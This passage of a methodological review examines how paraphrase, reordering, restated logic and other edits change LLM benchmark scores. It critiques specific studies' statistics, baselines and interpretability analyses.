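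The researchers also looked for faulty paraphrases automatically by comparing the models' answers. They treated a paraphrase as suspect if at least six of the nine models got the original right and the paraphrase wrong, since models from several companies are unlikely to fail on the same sentence by chance. The procedure costs under $10 and needs no separate check of what the paraphrase means. In a test on ten specially written sets of statements, it flagged all eight errors that turned a true statement into a false one and none of the correct paraphrases.

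However, agreement between models cannot prove that a paraphrase is faulty, because models learn from similar text and can share a weakness. A wording that misleads nearly all of them would look like a faulty paraphrase, and removing it would hide a real failure.

### The MathCheck audit

The researchers then applied the procedure to MathCheck, a benchmark that pairs school word problems with rewrites by GPT-4 Turbo. They tested four models and flagged a rewrite if at least three got the original right and the rewrite wrong. They flagged four of the 129 groups, or 3.1 percent. The table shows how many groups each model answered correctly in both versions, calculated from the published percentages.

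| Model | All 129 groups | The 125 groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth because it had given the expected answer in three of the flagged groups, while the other models had failed all four. *FormInv* presents this as evidence that bad paraphrases had inflated GPT-4o's rank. But GPT-4o finished only one group behind DeepSeek V3 and two behind Claude Haiku, and its earlier lead over them was just as small. The audit shows that four doubtful questions can change the ranking of closely matched models, but not which model is better.

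Some of the flagged rewrites may be sound. In one group, the rewrite changes a daily time of 0.5 hours to 30 minutes, and all four models answered 2,100 instead of 35. If the rewrite still asked for hours, it was fair and the models failed to convert. In another group, three models gave the full length of a throw, 1,200 feet, when the expected answer was 200 feet, the distance by which the throw exceeded a range. GPT-4o answered 200, so it may simply have parsed a wordy question more accurately. Removing every rewrite that most models get wrong penalises any model that gets it right.

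In a manual check of 40 groups, the researchers also found four faulty rewrites that were not among the four the procedure had flagged. One changed "four times as old" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The models still gave the expected answer, so there was no disagreement to detect. Such errors add few false failures, but they make 3.1 percent a poor estimate of the share of rewrites that are wrong.

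### How small errors compound

Because full-consistency rates fall as the number of versions grows, they also magnify differences in accuracy. If errors are independent, a model that is right 95 percent of the time has a chance of $0.95^6$, or about 74 percent, of getting all six versions of a question right. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, the chance is about 53 percent, so a five-point difference in accuracy becomes a 20-point difference in consistency.

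On the 50 theorems, full-consistency rates ranged from 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82 percent for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. To see how much of that range came from compounding, the researchers shuffled each model's right and wrong marks among all the statements 10,000 times, recalculating the rate each time. Shuffling keeps a model's accuracy the same but breaks any link between its errors and particular theorems. The shuffled marks produced a gap of 40.3 points between the best and worst models, more than the real gap of 32 points. Differences in accuracy were therefore enough to explain the whole range.

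The real consistency rates were about nine points higher on average than the shuffled ones, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance for six of the eight models in this test. The real rates are higher because errors cluster on the same theorems. For example, a model might make 15 errors on 50 theorems with six versions each. It is fully consistent on 70 percent of the theorems if each error falls on a different one, but on 90 percent if the errors fall on only five theorems, three on each.

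*FormInv* correctly treats this clustering as the part of the result that arithmetic cannot explain. The clustering means that a model which fails one version of a theorem tends to fail others too, as it would if some theorems were harder. It does not measure sensitivity to wording, because the errors would be more spread out if wording alone decided which answers were wrong.

The same calculation changes how the paraphrase results of Faghih and colleagues should be read. GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7 percent over all versions of the GSM8K questions, which had 9.4 versions each on average. If its errors were independent, it would get every version right for only about 36 percent of questions, but the reported figure was 70 percent. Even 70 percent may be too low. The study also reports that GPT-4.1 gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 15.05 percent of the questions. At most another 6 percent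 could be wrong in every version, because the model got 94 percent of the originals right. It would then have every version right for at least 79 percent of questions, so the 70 and 15.05 percent figures cannot come from the same questions and scoring.

### Testing only what the model got right

To remove the effect of hard theorems, the researchers also calculated how often a model failed at least one paraphrase of a theorem it had judged correctly in the original wording, leaving out the paraphrases flagged in the audit. Of the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed at least one paraphrase for 41.9 percent and DeepSeek V3 for 4.7 percent.

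This measure is subject to the compounding problem, although *FormInv* says it is immune, because a single failure among about six paraphrases is enough to count. If the failures were independent, the two rates would correspond to about 9 percent and 1 percent per paraphrase. Claude Haiku would still clearly be the less stable model, but the gap would be about eight points per paraphrase instead of 37. The full *FormInv* paper reports that more accurate models tended to have lower rates, with a correlation of −0.57, and drops the workshop abstract's description of the measure as largely independent of accuracy.

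The measured failure rate also depends on whether the correct answer is "true" or "false". All the original theorems were true, so the researchers made a subtly false version of each one and had Claude paraphrase it. Claude Haiku wrongly accepted at least one paraphrase for 14.6 percent of the false statements it had originally rejected, but wrongly rejected at least one for 39.6 percent of the true statements it had originally accepted. For Claude Sonnet, the rates were 6.7 and 12.8 percent. Unfamiliar wording seems to make these models more likely to answer "false", so a test made only of true statements makes them look less stable than a balanced one would.

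### Asking the same question twice

Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, a model in principle always picks the most likely token, but *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that hardware effects can still change the output. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, so the study ran it three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. About 96 percent of the cases were valid in each run, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid cases varied between runs.

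A *repeat-run baseline* measures how often a model's answer changes when the question stays the same. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used one when testing three models on logic problems and equivalent restatements. Between 21.1 and 37.5 percent of answers changed after the restatement, about 20 points more than when the models answered the original problems again. If the excess was close to 20 points for every model, the models were about equally sensitive to form, and the one with the highest rate had it mainly because its answers varied most between repeat runs.

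Subtracting the baseline correctly requires repeat runs of both versions. Let p be a model's chance of answering the original correctly, and q its chance on the changed version. If an answer counts only as right or wrong, the chance that two runs disagree is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one run of each version:} \quad & p(1-q) + q(1-p) \\
\text{two runs of the original:} \quad & 2p(1-p) \\
\text{two runs of the changed version:} \quad & 2q(1-q)
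\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves (p − q)², which is zero when the change doesn't affect the model's chances. For example, if p and q are both 0.6, two answers disagree 48 percent of the time, whether they are to different versions or the same one.

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the versions disagree 42 percent of the time, while repeat runs disagree 18 percent of the time on the original and 48 percent on the changed version. Subtracting the average of the two repeat-run rates, 33 percent, leaves 9 percentage points. Subtracting only the original's 18 percent leaves 24 points, which overstates the effect.

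Liu and colleagues reran only the original problems. The restatements were harder, with accuracy falling by up to 20 points, so answers to them probably varied more from run to run. The 20-point excess is therefore probably too high. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because Qwen3-Next-80B changed 2.6 percent of its answers when it was given the original problems again and 19.2 percent between two kinds of restatement.

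They also tried to rule out added difficulty by looking at the direction of the changes. When o3 went from one kind of restatement to another, 12.5 percent of its answers changed from right to wrong and 10.8 percent changed from wrong to right. This shows that form matters even between versions of similar difficulty, but the restatements may still be harder than the original problems, as the accuracy drop suggests.

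### Why zero temperature is not enough

Many studies set the temperature to zero instead of repeating their runs. This removes most random variation, but it doesn't show which answers were only slightly more probable than the alternative. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49% will answer "yes" every time at zero temperature, and almost any edit could change the answer to "no". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a related pattern in hardware effects, which barely changed the probabilities of tokens that were almost certain or almost impossible but significantly changed probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

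*FormInv* checked for near-ties by sampling eight answers to each statement at a temperature of 0.7. It counted a failure as systematic if at most two of the eight answers were right. Claude Haiku had systematic failures on 35.4 percent of the theorems it had originally judged correctly, and failures of any kind on 37.5 percent. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 10.6 and 12.8 percent. Near-ties accounted for only about two percentage points for each model, so most of the failures were reproducible.

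Researchers can also compare the edit they are studying with a neutral edit of the same size. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1 percent, about seven fewer questions, so the first figure is weak evidence of gender bias by itself. They then re-examined an earlier study of medical decisions, comparing its edits with paraphrases that changed about as many tokens. Only five of 120 tests still showed a significant effect, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5 percent threshold. The method can find real effects, since it detected a small gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

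Paraphrase cannot serve as the neutral edit in a comparison of classes of change, because it is one of the edits being tested. Repeat runs of the same prompt are a better baseline, and matching the edits by size is still useful.

### Dividing the variation between questions, wording and chance

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) presents an early way to estimate how much wording matters. People wrote 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 common-sense problems, and one of the researchers checked every paraphrase. A typical problem is to decide whether a new fact, such as a bowling ball falling in the gutter, makes it more or less likely that the bowler is getting a strike.

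Their main measure was the chance that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, and E stands for the average over all problems, this chance is

$$P_C = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time. If it gets every paraphrase right for 80 percent of the problems and none right for the rest, P_C is 1. If it gets 80 percent of the paraphrases right for every problem, P_C is 0.68. The share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording is E[θ(1 − θ)] divided by A(1 − A), where A is overall accuracy.

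For RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 trained on these tasks, the published figures imply that wording accounts for about 38 to 45 percent of the variation in correctness, which is different from the share of errors that wording causes. The figure is now mainly of historical interest. Some of the paraphrases also added details, such as changing "got a discount" to "saved 10% with a coupon". On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was less consistent on human paraphrases than on machine-written ones, which stayed closer to the original wording. Studies that use only machine-written paraphrases may therefore understate the problem.

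Srikanth and colleagues had no separate term for random changes between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures that part by taking several answers to each question, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates questions, wording and repeat runs. For right-or-wrong answers, let μ<sub>ij</sub> be the chance of a right answer to version j of question i, and μ<sub>i</sub> its average over the versions. Then

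$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(\mu_i)}_{\text{questions}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_i\left[\mathrm{Var}_j(\mu_{ij})\right]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{ij}\left[\mu_{ij}(1-\mu_{ij})\right]}_{\text{repeat runs}}$$

If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on every version of every question, all the variation belongs in the last term. In the two-part split that Romanou and colleagues used, that variation would appear as an effect of wording.

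### How the choice of edits decides the ranking

Even with sound rewrites and repeat runs, a model's ranking depends on which edits a benchmark includes. In *FormInv*, no model was best on all eight families of paraphrase. When a paraphrase swapped the sides of a comparison, GPT-4o made no errors, but Claude Sonnet failed on 16.7 percent of the statements. When one spelled out a definition, GPT-4o failed on 10 percent and Claude Sonnet on 6 percent.

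Suppose a benchmark uses only these two families, and a share λ of its items are swapped comparisons. GPT-4o's failure rate is then 10(1 − λ) percent, and Claude Sonnet's is 16.7λ + 6(1 − λ) percent. GPT-4o fails less often than Claude Sonnet only if λ is above about 0.19, so whoever sets the mix determines which model ranks higher, even if they don't intend to.

The principle is sound, but the example is based on very few statements. The gap on definitions was two theorems out of 50. In a larger set of 103 theorems, Claude Sonnet's failure rate on swapped comparisons fell to 8.3 percent, or about two statements out of 24. One of the model's errors is also debatable. It agreed that the square root of any real number x is at least zero, but disagreed that zero is at most the square root of x. These answers contradict each other, but the second is defensible in ordinary mathematics, where negative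 numbers have no real square root. Lean, the proof language behind the benchmark, defines those roots as zero, but the question did not mention this.

The same arithmetic applies to whole classes of change. The average for "schema change", for example, depends on how many of the changes rename columns and how many split tables.

### What a ranking of classes needs

Before readers can trust a ranking of classes of change, the study behind it should report:

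- the share of faulty rewrites in each class, based on a check of the final text against the original question;
- results for all the classes on the same questions and models, along with the size of the edits;
- failure rates per version and for each kind of edit within a class;
- repeat runs of both the original and the changed questions;
- a margin of error for the gap between classes, calculated from matched questions.

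The table shows how seven of the studies compare on meaning and repeat runs, and what else limits them.

| Study | Check that the meaning stayed the same | Repeat runs | Other limit on ranking classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Guo | Model judges for rewordings, fixed rules for other edits | None reported | Results depend on which model wrote the paraphrases |
| Romanou and colleagues | Human grades for paraphrases | None | Edits differ in size |
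| Zhou and colleagues | Logical rules, but a model wrote the English | None; zero temperature for four of six models | Renaming also changed the style |
| *Same Data, Different Schemas* | Same data in every schema | None | One class; no answer key |
| Faghih and colleagues | Automatic filters and a human review of about 1,250 pairs | None; deterministic settings | One class |
| *FormInv* | Algebra software, experts and agreement between models | Eight answers per statement, except for reasoning models | Paraphrase only; some small families |
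| Liu and colleagues | Logical rules | Original questions only | Restated logic only |

None of these studies meets every item on the list. *FormInv* comes closest, but it can rank only families of paraphrase. Zhang and Guo compared several classes of change on the same questions and matched the edits by size, so their design would need the fewest additions, namely repeat runs and a human check of the rewordings. Libert and colleagues ran every version of their insider-trading script 300 times, so chance is unlikely to explain their largest gaps, but their ranking covers only that scenario.

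## What stronger models, longer reasoning and training on variants change

Researchers can also investigate a failure by changing the model and keeping the questions the same. If a model stops failing on reordered questions after training on such questions, it probably failed because it lacked that training. If it stops failing when allowed to reason for longer, the changed questions probably needed more steps. A comparison between a weak model and a strong one is harder to interpret, because the two usually differ in size, training data and training method.

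### Easy questions in families of four

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The tasks come in families of four. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), so a family tests more than paraphrase.

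The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. When a family counted only if the model was consistently right, their average fell to 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 percent, and the weakest of 12 representative models scored 18.6 percent.

Kelly and colleagues present the gap as unreliability that ordinary scores hide, but the compounding that lowers full-consistency rates can account for most of it. If each family yields four independent answers, each right with probability p, then

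$$\text{right every time} = p^4, \qquad \text{right at least once} = 1-(1-p)^4$$

For p = 0.97, the first expression gives 88.5 percent, close to the leaders' average. For the weakest model, a p of about 0.657 gives its score of 18.6 percent. With that p, the second expression predicts at least one correct answer in 98.6 percent of families, and the published figures imply 98.7 percent. The family scores matter to anyone who needs a task done correctly every time, but they add little evidence that variants cause errors. Comparing four runs of one prompt with one run of each variant would test whether they do.

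The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because a seed question qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so only about a quarter could have come from difficulties with text or reasoning. The benchmark is good evidence that the best models still make elementary mistakes, but most of those mistakes were not caused by the question's wording.

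### Better models, not just bigger ones

*Hallucination-R1* trained a small model to write paraphrases that make other models answer factual questions wrongly. The table shows how often its paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions turned a right answer into a wrong one. A wrong answer counted only if another model judged that the paraphrase kept the question's meaning.

| Model answering | Right on the original | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
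|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.1% | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.3% | 48.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.5% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

A tenfold increase in size within the Qwen family made no difference to the failure rate. GPT-5 failed far less often than any of the other models, partly because it answered more of the original questions correctly. A model that gets only 31 percent of the originals right probably got some of those right by luck, and may then get the paraphrases wrong.

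All the rates may be too high, because training rewarded the paraphrase writer for causing errors, even when it did so by changing the meaning too subtly for the judge to notice. The figures are therefore better evidence of how models differ than of how often an ordinary rewording causes a mistake.

### Thirty competition problems, reworded

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrase on newer models and harder problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reworded all 30 problems from the 2026 AIME competition, and OpenAI's Codex then checked each rewrite.

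| System | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | 90.0% (27 problems) | 86.7% (26) |
| K2-Horizon, 7 billion parameters | 80.0% (24) | 70.0% (21) |
| Either model with proof checking | 100% (30) | 100% (30) |

The larger model's score fell by one problem and the smaller model's by three. Even if those three were the only results that changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The smaller model's results also seem to vary a lot between runs. Six of its first answers were wrong here, compared with one in another of the paper's tests on the original problems.

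The last row of the table comes from a system that makes a model prove its answers. The model solves the problem in ordinary language, and a second model translates the problem and the proposed answer into Lean. A third model, the judge, compares the translation with the original question. A fourth model then tries to prove the statement, and Lean checks the proof. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether the error is in the mathematics or the Lean code, and the system either solves the problem again or repairs the code.

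This removed the loss from paraphrase, but it does not show that the models became less sensitive to wording. On the original problems, the smaller model needed an average of five rounds of mathematical correction to reach a proved answer, and the larger one needed two. A system that can detect its mistakes and try again can recover from errors whatever their cause. Perfect scores on both versions can also hide any remaining effect of wording.

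Wording can still cause trouble when the system translates the problem into Lean. In tests by Feng and colleagues, even small rewordings often disrupted this step. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the Lean statement matches the question. In a separate test, Leang and colleagues switched off the check on translations, and the system certified answers to 11 of the 30 problems, five of them wrong. With the check on, it certified 19 answers, all correct.

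### What longer reasoning repairs

Extra reasoning has helped much more with some kinds of change than with others. Switching it on raised GPT-5.4-mini's full-consistency rate on logic questions by 25 points but left GPT-5.4's overall rate unchanged. In Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning helped far more with text and symbols than with pictures.

Longer reasoning did not protect GPT-5.4 from typing errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard slips lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in thinking mode, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. On clean text, its accuracy was almost the same with thinking on or off. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage. That is a strong claim to base on 100 questions, but the result gives no sign that longer reasoning compensates for misspelt input.

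The pattern fits the idea that these failures have different causes. A contraposed rule adds steps, which a model can work through if it reasons for longer. A misspelt word or a misread picture affects the information the model reasons from, so further reasoning may only build on the mistake.

It is harder to tell how much stronger models and longer reasoning help with irrelevant text, because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in the accuracy score. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant text lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.1 points with reasoning off and by 0.3 points with reasoning set to high. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by half a point or less at every setting. Many individual answers may still have changed. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding distracting statements turned 14.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's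 results from right to wrong and 14.6 percent from wrong to right, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Training on reordered and padded questions

An early training experiment showed that a model's sensitivity to the order of statements can depend directly on the problems it was trained on. In *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) used artificial arithmetic problems in which each statement gives a value or defines one from earlier values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on problems with the statements in the order needed to solve them, and another on problems with the statements shuffled and up to four irrelevant ones added.

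They also tried a remedy that needs no such training. The first copy answered eight paraphrases of each problem, and they used its most common answer. The table shows accuracy for the three approaches.

| Order of statements in the test | Trained on solving order | Same model, vote over eight paraphrases | Trained on shuffled and padded problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving order | 77.6% | 64.6% | 80.8% |
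| Random | 43.8% | 62.6% | 80.0% |
| Reversed | 37.8% | 62.6% | 80.8% |

Training on shuffled problems removed the effect of order almost completely, but the experiment exaggerates the original weakness. The first copy of the model was trained only on neatly ordered problems and may have learned to rely on that order. The experiment is therefore good evidence that narrow training can cause the failure, but poor evidence of how much order matters to a model with broader training. Voting made the scores more even, partly by lowering accuracy on the problems where it had been highest.

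Training used at most four irrelevant statements per problem, but the trained model also did better than the alternatives on arithmetic problems with up to 40. On the logic problems, where each value was true or false, voting worked better than training for the 3B model. Yao and colleagues left paraphrase to future work, so their results don't show whether a model trained to ignore order would also handle new wording better.

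### Training on difficult paraphrases

Hallucination-R1 trained Qwen3-8B on difficult rewordings of factual questions, then tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each question. The training questions came from SimpleQuestions, the first dataset in the table. PopQA is a different set of factual questions.

| Test questions | Right on every paraphrase, before and after training | Right on at least one, before and after |
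|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| PopQA | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |

On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions with both right and wrong answers fell from 32 to about 19 percent. The model became more consistent but could not answer more questions than before, which suggests that some of its earlier errors came from failing to retrieve facts it had already learned. This supports the view that wording affects whether a model can retrieve what it knows, at least for a model of this size.

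Qwen3-8B also improved on paraphrases written by three other models, so it had not merely adapted to one writer's style. On DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, for example, the share of SimpleQuestions items it got right every time rose from 5.7 to 18.3 percent. But these gains are relative to the same model before this training. Comparing it with a copy trained on the original questions or on ordinary paraphrases would show whether the difficult paraphrases were necessary. The test covered only paraphrases and required recalling facts more than reasoning.

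### Giving a model the logical structure

Liu and colleagues first tried to fix failures on restated logic by adding the relevant equivalence rules to the prompt, both as formulas and in plain language. On problems that mixed several kinds of restatement, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 67.7 to 70.4 percent, and Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 66.9 to 66.1 percent. Either these models already knew the rules or reading them did not help much in applying them.

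Their alternative, LoGIST, gives the model a compact description of each problem's logic. A program turns the premises into a *decision diagram*, which asks whether each fact is true and follows a branch for each answer. The diagram ends in 1 if the premises can all hold together and in 0 if they cannot. For the premises "It is raining" and "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", it works like this:

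```text
Is the ground wet?
  no  -> 0
  yes -> Is it raining?
           no  -> 0
           yes -> 1
```

Replacing the second premise with its contrapositive produces the same diagram. Equivalent premises about the same facts always give the same diagram if the program processes the facts in the same order. A separate network converts the diagram into a list of numbers that the language model can use while it reasons.

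The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems with ordinary "if … then" rules, then tested it on restatements it had not been trained on. The table shows results for the mixed restatements, with and without the diagram. One method trained the model on worked solutions, while the other two, PPO and GRPO, used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

| Training method | Answers that changed, without → with diagram | Accuracy, without → with diagram |
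|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 19.0% → 15.8% | 63.5% → 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% → 13.9% | 61.8% → 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% → 16.6% | 62.7% → 66.8% |

The diagram roughly halved the changes under reinforcement learning but had much less effect after training on worked solutions, which had already made the model steadier. The gains carried over to double negation, De Morgan's laws and rewriting "if P then Q" as "not P or Q", none of which appeared in the training problems. When the researchers used GRPO to train the model on two other sets of logic puzzles, accuracy on those sets also rose by about three points. They did not test new vocabulary or database schemas.

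These results are weaker evidence about the language model than the transfer suggests. The program identifies the two versions as equivalent and supplies the same diagram for both, so we should expect some extra consistency even if the model never learns to recognise the equivalence from the text.

The diagram may also reveal part of the answer. The published procedure starts from the fact in question, which in the example is whether the ground is wet. The "no" branch leads straight to 0, so the first line shows that the ground must be wet. The model evidently could not use this hint reliably, since its accuracy never exceeded 73 percent. Putting the diagram into the prompt as text left accuracy almost unchanged and raised the share of changed answers from 19.0 to 21.3 percent.

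In all three training experiments, the gains extended to new examples of the kind of change the model had practised or received help with. None tested whether the gains carried over to a different kind of change. The closest test comes from databases, where Code Llama learned to ignore unneeded tables but got no better at handling tables that had been split. A model may therefore need separate practice for each kind of change.

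### Which failures are fading

Reordering the statements in a simple problem now does little damage to stronger models. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shuffling statements about who is in front of whom changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Scrambled text also does much less damage to the best models than it used to. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 percent on distorted competition problems.

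Errors caused by restating relations have been more persistent. When the same logic study rewrote the premises as well as shuffling them, GPT-4.1 lost a further 9.1 points and GPT-5 a further 11.2. The rewriting used converse phrasing, which would turn "Ana is in front of Ben" into "Ben is behind Ana". The loss may reflect the extra work of converting such statements before combining them, but GPT-5's loss was no smaller even though it is the more advanced model. Negation caused trouble for newer models too. Qwen3.5-27B kept its original answer on 75.2 percent of problems after a change of grammar, but on 60.2 percent when the new version used negation.

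Ordinary paraphrase mostly causes small average losses in strong models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point on multiple-choice questions, and the larger K2-Horizon model solved one fewer competition problem. Humanity's First Exam covers a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but its published averages don't separate the effects of changes in wording from those of changes to objects and layout.

Renaming parts of a schema seems to be becoming less of a problem, while reorganising it still causes errors. The evidence is thin. It comes from the database agent that could look up coded names and from the spreadsheet tests, where new headers did little harm but splitting or merging sheets did a lot. Neither shows how the newest models handle the split and merged tables that caused errors for Code Llama.

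Newer models do not always handle such changes better. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight recent models on scientific tasks with several exchanges. Across 13 kinds of change, average accuracy fell from 88.7 to 83.2 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 4.6 points, while the weaker V4 Flash lost 3.7. After the changes, GPT-5.6 scored 82.2 percent and the older GPT-5.5 scored 85.9 percent.

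## Evidence from inside the models, and explanations of the failures

A changed answer shows that an edit affected the model, but not where or why. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also examine the model's internal steps between question and answer, but few have done this for rewording. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) notes that knowledge about paraphrase still comes largely from comparing outputs.

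### Reading, copying and switching off parts of a model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, between 28 and 80 in most of the models below. In each layer, attention brings information from other tokens into each token's hidden state, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Normally the model predicts the next token from only the last layer's hidden state.

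The *logit lens* makes that conversion early. If $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ and $W$ is the matrix the model uses for its final prediction, then

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W h^{(l)}\right)$$

gives the probabilities the model would assign if it stopped at that layer. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities.) *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) used this tool on Llama 3.2 3B, with five wordings of an instruction to count repeated tokens. The right answer was 10. With two of the wordings, the lens showed 10 just before one of the last layers, but the model then answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. So a wording can spoil an answer after the model has apparently worked it out, at least in this one small example.

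*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run into another and checks whether the output follows. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) did this with prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". A second prompt might, for example, have "doctor" in place of "linguist". If copying one hidden state from the first run into the second makes the model output "linguist", that state carried the information. In early layers, copying the state at the word "linguist" has this effect. In late layers, copying the state at the last word of the prompt does, because attention has moved the information there by then.

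*Ablation* switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero. If a wrong answer then becomes right, the component may have contributed to the mistake. But disturbing a model at random can also correct a mistake, so the result must be compared with ablating randomly chosen components.

### New names and number formats

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) applied all three tools to lightly edited GSM8K problems. They changed people's names in 341 problems and the format of numbers in another 336, for example "$5" to "5 dollars" or "60%" to "60 percent". Three models answered both versions with randomness switched off. They define a flip as a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

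| Model | Flips, all 677 pairs | New names | New number format | Failures fixed by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

Changing number formats did more damage than changing names in every model, but the rates are suspiciously high. If Mistral-7B went from right to wrong on 63.1 percent of the number pairs, it must have solved at least that share of the original problems. But *Syntactic Blind Spots* reports 48.3 percent accuracy for a Mistral model of this size on GSM8K, and *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports 39.7 percent for a slightly later version. Either the selected problems were unusually easy, or the count includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

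The logit lens showed that the two runs began to favour different tokens about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in stable ones. Han and colleagues also measured whether the difference between the runs kept growing. Let $\Delta_l$ be the difference between their logit-lens probabilities at layer $l$, $l_0$ the first layer where their top tokens differ, and $L$ the number of layers. The *cascading amplification index* is the share of later steps at which the difference grows:

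$$\text{CAI} = \frac{1}{L-l_0}\sum_{l=l_0}^{L-1}\mathbf{1}\left[\Delta_{l+1} > \Delta_l\right]$$

If the difference goes from 0.1 to 0.2, then to 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, it grows at three of the four steps, so the index is 0.75. A tiny rise adds as much to the index as a large one.

Flipped pairs had a slightly higher average index than stable pairs in all three models (0.616 against 0.545 for Mistral, and 0.500 against 0.472 for Qwen). The usual measure of such a predictor is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher index than a randomly chosen stable one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The index's AUC was 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen, so even for Mistral the stable pair would have the higher index about a third of the time. For Qwen, the layer at which the runs first diverged was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.605.

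Han and colleagues conclude from the patching results that failures are localised in Llama and spread out in the other two models. But the near-zero rates for Mistral and Qwen are odd, because copying the original hidden states into every changed position at the first layer should nearly recreate the original question, which the model had answered correctly. One possible reason is that the tokens were misaligned, since changing "$5" to "5 dollars" can shift the positions of later tokens, and each model splits text into tokens differently. The contrast between Llama and the other models may therefore be partly due to how the original and changed texts were aligned.

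The ablation results lack a comparison with random disturbance. Switching off attention in some layer fixed 27 of Mistral's 60 failures, and switching off some layer's feed-forward network fixed 29 of Qwen's. But each failure was tested about 30 times, once per layer. If each test had a 2 percent chance of correcting the answer by luck, 32 independent tests would correct about 48 percent of the failures.

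As a further test, Han and colleagues tried to repair the models. The best method for Llama added a correction to its hidden states and fixed 27 of 222 failures (12%), compared with 14 of 195 (7%) for Qwen and 16 of 305 (5%) for Mistral. Most failures remained in all three models. Han and colleagues take the order of these rates as support for their classification of failures, but each class was represented by only one model, so any other difference between the models could explain the order.

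### Misspelt words and diverted attention

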